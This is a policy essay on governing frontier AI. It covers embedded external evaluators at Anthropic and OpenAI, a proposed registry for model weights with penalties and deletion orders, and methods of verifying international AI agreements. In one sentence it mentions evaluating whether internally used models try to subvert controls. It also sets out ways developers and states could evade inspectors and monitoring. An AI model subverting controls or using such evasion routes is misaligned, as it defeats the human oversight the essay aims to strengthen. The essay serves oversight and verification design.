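Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access to their models voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. The terms varied, and when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

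Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") (2026).

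Among the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's redactions had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

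OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, partly on whether models used internally try to subvert controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

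NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal.

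SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The lack of authority matters most for a registry, and a legal right of entry would fix it. The ties are harder to avoid because the pool of experts is small. Cuéllar and Ball both worked on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to California's law (Ziosi et al.). Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has joined OpenAI.

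The shortage of staff looks solvable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. Four reviews of that size a year at each of five developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or roughly 12 full-time inspectors. The inspectors would also need to inventory weights, because the assignments announced so far concern how models behave and how fast research is moving.

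Governments must also decide who employs the inspectors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are roughly five frontier developers. McKernon and colleagues also want government to run the registry. They cite the failures of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the shortcomings in Boeing's certification of its own aircraft. The FRONTIER Act would instead use licensed private verifiers and require an annual report to Congress on their independence.

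### Who would refuse an unregistered model?

McKernon and colleagues would rely more on customers than on inspectors to enforce a registry. Anyone using a model large enough to qualify would have to verify that it was registered, or pay a fine that rose with the scale of use. Similar duties already exist for banks, which must identify their customers, for pharmacies, which must check that a prescriber is licensed, and for employers, who can be punished for hiring people who aren't legally allowed to work. The registry would give each model a public number, and its developer could display a certificate. The duty to verify registration would begin 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, and officials would concentrate on businesses, since prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money.

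This would put strong pressure on a developer that wants to sell and would need few officials. But a customer of a hosted model sees only the number on the screen, so a developer could display a valid number while serving a different model. Customers also can't easily tell whether a supposedly small model is below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect large clients to demand a guarantee in the contract, which would at least let them sue if it proved false.

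Four kinds of organisation could apply the ban on behalf of everyone else:

| Who | What they could demand | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | A registration number before a large training run | Developers with their own chips |
| App stores | The number of every large model an app uses | Websites and direct API sales |
| Public buyers | A number and a right of inspection in each contract | Developers that don't sell to government |
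| Insurers | Registration as a condition of cover | Companies that buy no cover |

Compute providers are the most useful for enforcing a registry because they can act before the model exists. App stores are few and easy to supervise, but they would mostly relay what app makers told them. Insurers have a reason to check carefully because they pay when something goes wrong, but only if businesses buy the cover.

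Public buyers could be the first to check models' registration numbers, because a government can usually set terms for its own contracts without regulating anyone else's. The check would need only the registry, whereas Khan notes that the procurement rule in OpenAI's blueprint depends on tests and assessors that don't exist yet.

### How large a penalty?

A company that expects to gain from breaking a rule will be deterred only if:

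penalty > gain ÷ probability that officials find out

Suppose hiding a model is worth $500 million to a developer, and officials have a 20% chance of discovering it. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the daily penalty of $1,000 would take more than 6,800 years to reach that amount. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, breaches of the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. At that maximum, the penalty for a single violation would take nearly seven years to reach $2.5 billion.

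McKernon and colleagues prefer penalties set as a percentage of annual turnover. They cite Pfizer, which in 2009 had to pay $2.3 billion, or 4.6% of its turnover, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. Better inspection would also reduce the penalty needed. If officials had an 80% chance of finding the model, $625 million would be enough.

New York's daily penalty is the same for filing false information as for filing nothing, although the attorney general can seek more. A registry should punish lying much more harshly than filing late, and require a named executive to sign each entry and be personally responsible for it.

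### Ordering a company to delete a model

A fine leaves the model in use, but the US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition images and any models made from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

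For a frontier model, a deletion order could work as follows:

1. Every registered custodian stops running and copying the model.
2. One custodian seals a copy under the court's control, in case an appeal succeeds.
3. The others delete their copies and sign a statement saying so. If the weights are encrypted, destroying the key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, including backups.
4. Inspectors search the custodians' storage for the registered hash and for files with a matching fingerprint.

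The order should also cover checkpoints saved after the violation began, or the developer could quickly rebuild the model from one of them. Even then, nobody can prove that an employee didn't keep a copy. But if a copy is found later, the signed statements make it strong evidence of a crime.

The order should also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, which inspectors can usually identify by comparing weights. How to treat a distilled student depends on the reason for the order. Officials can test the student for a dangerous ability the original had, but if the problem was stolen data, they would have to show that the student benefited from it, which is much harder. Businesses that built on the model in good faith should get time to replace it, unless it is dangerous.

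An order against published weights could bind hosts and businesses but would leave private copies untouched.

### A cloud customer trains in secret

Suppose a start-up rents 20,000 chips from an American cloud provider and says it is running scientific simulations, but trains a language model instead. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, the training run passes 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 after about 21 weeks. At $5 per chip-hour, reaching 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million.

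None of the American registers would list this start-up, because its revenue and spending are too low. It would have to publish a report if it released the model, but by then the weights would have existed for months.

In a registry that met all seven requirements, the provider would establish who owned the start-up and report any customer that passed 10^25 FLOP. In the third week, officials would find no matching entry and ask for an explanation. An honest customer could show an inspector its software and results. If the start-up refused, the provider would have to suspend the account, with about four months of training left, and preserve the checkpoints on its servers. If the start-up admitted the run and registered, a modest fine would be enough, because the purpose is to get the model registered.

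A more careful start-up would rent compute from several providers through shell companies, or rent it abroad. Officials might then learn of the model only when a business customer asked for its registration number. If the start-up never sold access, officials would have to rely on comparing its compute use with its declarations, and they might not know which company to examine.

### A registered developer hides an internal version

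Suppose a registered developer trains its current model further and uses the new version internally without telling anyone outside the company. Thousands of agents based on the new version write code and run experiments there.

New York officials might not notice. The developer's disclosure statement would still be valid because it names only the company. The developer wouldn't owe a model report, because the RAISE Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It would have to send a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, but normally only every three months.

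Internal use has already caused serious incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model's first use outside the training team is therefore a better deadline for registration than its public release.

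With registered hashes, an inspector could look directly for a hidden version of a model. If it ran on 2% of the developer's servers, checking the hashes on 150 randomly chosen servers would give a 95% chance of finding it. The inspector wouldn't need to decide whether it was a new model or only a minor update, because its hash would not match any registered version in either case.

Embedded evaluators might hear about the version sooner. METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the same tools as the company's own risk team and would probably come across it. OpenAI's assessors are less likely to, though Apollo is at least looking at internal use. Neither company has said its evaluators must tell a public authority, and redactions could keep the details out of a published report. The law should let evaluators report a suspected unregistered model to the registry in confidence, with nothing redacted.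 The FRONTIER Act has a similar channel, but its verifiers would only be obliged to use it for an imminent catastrophic risk.

The developer should then have to register the version and pay a penalty for concealing it. The developer should have to stop using the version only if tests showed that it was dangerous. Customers and app stores could never have refused the version because nobody offered it to them, so only checks inside the company could detect it.

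### Risks that the registry would create

A list of everyone who holds frontier weights would be valuable to a spy. The registry could partly address this by following the American firearms system, holding only the custodians' names and leaving records of sites and copies with the custodians. Inspectors are the greater danger, because a spy who recruited one could gain access to several developers. Inspectors should read hashes and logs without receiving the weights, and follow the same access rules as the developers' employees.

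Registration could also burden small developers. A US executive order on pathogen security, reproduced by CustomsMobile, records concerns that costly, complex compliance could discourage legitimate research. Khan warns that audits could become a toll on start-ups that reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays. A company that can spend $350 million on one training run can afford to compute a hash and fill in a form. Annual audits and strong security cost much more, so the government could reasonably pay for a newcomer's first inspection. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities, which is sensible as long as the universities don't hold copies of unpublished frontier weights.

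The danger of political abuse is more serious. Once cloud providers and app stores must refuse unregistered models, an official who can withhold a registration number can shut a company down. The order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed how far officials may go without giving reasons. Registration should therefore be automatic. A developer that submits a complete form should get its number within a few days, whatever officials think of the model. McKernon and colleagues likewise want to keep licensing and compulsory standards out of the registry. Only a court should be able to remove a model from the registry. This limit would also help the registry survive a free-speech challenge.

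The FRONTIER Act would usefully limit emergency orders. The government would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, justify it at a fast hearing, and defend it in federal court if the developer appealed. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official might still cite a different ground, such as export control.

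Officials would still have some discretion over permits to transfer weights, even with published criteria and a deadline. Khan explains that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. That rule would protect companies from deliberate delay, but it is too risky for weight transfers, because nobody can recall a copy once it has been sent. If officials miss the deadline for a transfer, a judge should decide whether to allow it.

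## Could a registry support an agreement between countries?

A national registry depends on officials wanting to know about every model in the country. In an agreement between countries, a government may want to keep a model off its register, because it owns the model or wants the company that built it to win. It can steer its own inspectors away from a site, order a cloud provider to keep quiet and arrest an employee who talks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the two sides the prover, which has to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier, which checks. They note that a chip maker might collude with its own government, so the verifier shouldn't simply accept the maker's figures for how fast its chips run.

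When a company breaks the rules, other countries may not know whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest that they should expect the host government to notice and report the violation before foreign inspectors do, and treat silence as a sign of complicity. A government with a working national registry would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

### How nuclear inspectors find missing material

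Proposals for checking AI agreements often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes accounting for material as the centre of the IAEA's system, with seals, cameras and inspections to support it. A plant's operator declares its stock and records everything that arrives or leaves. Inspectors check the books, then measure what is there:

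material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant started the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and shipped 190. It should hold 510. If inspectors measure 507, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error, since plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. The IAEA compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. A 1% error on 510 kilograms is about 5 kilograms, so a plant twice as large could lose a significant quantity without the loss exceeding the measurement error. This is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

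### Why the method fails for weights and works for chips

Suppose a developer declares 40 copies of a model and secretly sends a 41st to a military laboratory. Copying leaves the declared 40 in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing, however accurate the count. The significant quantity, meaning the smallest diversion that matters, is also a single copy.

Chips can be accounted for by simple arithmetic: the number made or bought, minus the number sold or scrapped, should equal the number on site. Serial numbers make the count exact, which isn't possible for plutonium. Baker and colleagues also prefer accounting for chips rather than data, algorithms or electricity, because chips are both specialised and bulky.

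The significant quantity for chips is harder to set because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for the chip accounts, about 8,000 chips could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a year. Two years later, at that rate of decline, fewer than 900 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time.

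Inspectors would also start with an incomplete inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures to show that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which is over 100 times the 8,000 in the example.

Satellites can find some of the missing chips. They reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023), because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. An 8,000-chip site is therefore slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket,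 and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary compute falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail. They concede that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

### Inspections, sensors and staff

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Countries can use five without the suspected country's permission: satellites, energy data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require that country's permission. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports from the chips, work only if manufacturers build them into the chips.

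In a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that allowed each country 18 inspections a year, mostly to count specific hardware. They also list ways to cheat, such as altering the logs or training the model in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. A shared list of developers would therefore offer little protection against a state that could move the training to its army.

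Baker and colleagues want organisations to declare both the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. The second declaration would include weights, training and usage data, and code. The verifier would then check four things:

- The declared models and outputs came from the declared work.
- That work followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large hidden clusters exist.

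Anyone cheating would exploit the weakest of the four checks, so strengthening only the other three would achieve little. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely separate layers of verification, each of which could cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

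The sensors would support a more detailed version of chip accounting. Meters would show how many hours each chip was busy, and the verifier would calculate how many of those hours the declared work explained:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% efficiency, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take about 6.7 million chip-hours. If the meters recorded 9 million, the developer would have to account for the other 2.3 million. The verifier should assume high efficiency, because otherwise a skilled developer could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours in secret.

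The whistleblower scheme is meant to work even if the state is hostile. Staff would regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so the state couldn't tell who had reported something. The scheme could still fail if the state staffed the project with only a few very loyal people, but Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months, and large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees.

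To protect secrets, the verifier could run its tests on a small cluster guarded by both sides. Weights and data would go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Both sides would have to trust the cluster's hardware, which is difficult when one of them may have made the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world to avoid that problem. The verifier would hash and timestamp all traffic in both directions. The data centre's operator would later have to show, on request, that its declared work matched the hashes. The record might also show a 2-terabyte file of weights leaving, but a busy video service routinely sends that much, and the record would not show a file that someone carried out on a drive.

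### How soon the tools could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal verification tools weren't yet technically feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Baker and colleagues likewise think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers of verification until research advances substantially. Wasil and colleagues expect some chip-based tools to take several years.

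*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying out video inspections, location checks and similar tools on exported chips first. This is a sensible start because exporters need the checks whether or not anyone signs a treaty. But buyers accept the checks to get the chips, and a government that makes its own chips has no such reason to cooperate.

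### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have drafted a complete treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would verify compliance for itself, since each would assume the other was hiding chips.

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro, and further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the treaty. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would have to report the code, the data and an estimate of the compute to a joint technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but the technical body could request checkpoints and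 the finished model. Only monitored sites could have clusters more powerful than 16 H100s.

This amounts to a model registry with veto power, and it would register models before training instead of at release. The technical body could also end up holding copies of many countries' models, and the draft's promise of "robust security practices" is weak protection for such a collection.

The 16-chip limit restricts training much more than use. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to do enough training to reach the ban on new models, though only six months to reach the limit for older ones. But they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter, so someone with a hidden copy of an existing frontier model could run it on an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that controlling the use of models would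 require more invasive measures, which is why they want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency.

| Proposal | What states or developers declare | What the verifier sees | Protection for secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
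| Wasil and colleagues | Data centres and chips | Chip identifiers, activity logs, training records | Limited access for inspectors | Inspections soon; some chip-based tools in several years |
| Baker and colleagues | Large clusters and their use, including weights, data and code | Test results, sensor readings, staff | Jointly guarded clusters or secure chips | Staff-based checks soon; technical layers need major research |
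| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | Work done in each data centre | Hashes of traffic, compared with declared work | Hashes don't reveal the traffic | Research proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10^22 FLOP, with code and data | The training site, and checkpoints on request | No data leaves with inspectors; access logs | Inspectors first; chip-based tools later |

### Would a register of models add anything?

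Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements that work by controlling hardware. Seven included a register of chip locations, but the policies they list do not include a register of weights. Considering only hardware agreements weakens the comparison as evidence against a register of weights. There is still good reason to concentrate on chips, because a state that wanted to hide a model would leave it off the register, and foreign inspectors would probably have to find the chips before they could find the model.

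Some agreements wouldn't need information about models. Baker and colleagues explain that if countries agreed only to limit how much computing power each could own, the verifier would need just the declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters. Those declarations are also less sensitive than information about models. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, but no developer would willingly give a rival country its weights.

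A model register could help support an agreement because a chip count can't distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two missiles as identical from the outside but carrying different warheads, so counting missiles wasn't enough. The paper points out that AI has no equally objective test for whether a system will cause harm. There is an objective test, however, for whether two files are the same.

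Suppose an agreement lets countries deploy a powerful model widely only after it passes certain tests. An inspector visits a registered data centre and finds 10,000 registered chips answering users' questions. The inspector can use the chip register to confirm that the hardware is where it should be, but also needs to know whether the chips are running the model that passed. Comparing the hash of the running model's weights with the registered hash would show this, provided the inspector could trust the hardware that reported the running model's hash.

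The draft treaty would need something similar to enforce its lower limit for older models. Inspectors would have to recognise the weights a training run started from. Otherwise a state could pass off an older model as a new one and claim the higher limit, or divide a long programme into several runs that each stayed below 10^23 FLOP. If each run's registry entry contained the hashes of its starting and finished weights, inspectors could connect the runs and add up their compute.

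A limit on the amount of compute needs only a chip register, while rules about which models a country may use, or how it may use them, also need a register of model weights. The chip register should come first, because inspectors with a list of weight hashes but no list of data centres wouldn't know where to look.

The shared model register could contain very little. Each country could keep its own entries and send the others only a daily Merkle root, which would stop it from quietly rewriting an entry later. An inspector could then ask to open the entry for a particular data centre.

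### The Paris Call and the UN

The diplomatic steps of November 2026 fall well short of such an agreement. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a French initiative. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* ("Some countries and technology companies signed a declaration on AI safety") lists six countries and ten companies and reports that others may still join, which may explain the difference. Neither list includes the United States or China.

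The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results that aren't sensitive. They also see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, which could include the theft of weights. They call verification urgent, but the text doesn't require anyone to declare or register models, weights or chips. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. That is fair, but if each evaluation in the repository included the hash of the model tested, the signatories would have the beginnings of a shared register without negotiating a new agreement.

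UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that the framework could start with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). None of these reports mentions declarations or registration.

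In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not work, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Within a year, willing countries could declare their largest data centres, allow a few inspections and start exchanging hashes, but developing secure monitoring chips and installing them around the world would take longer.
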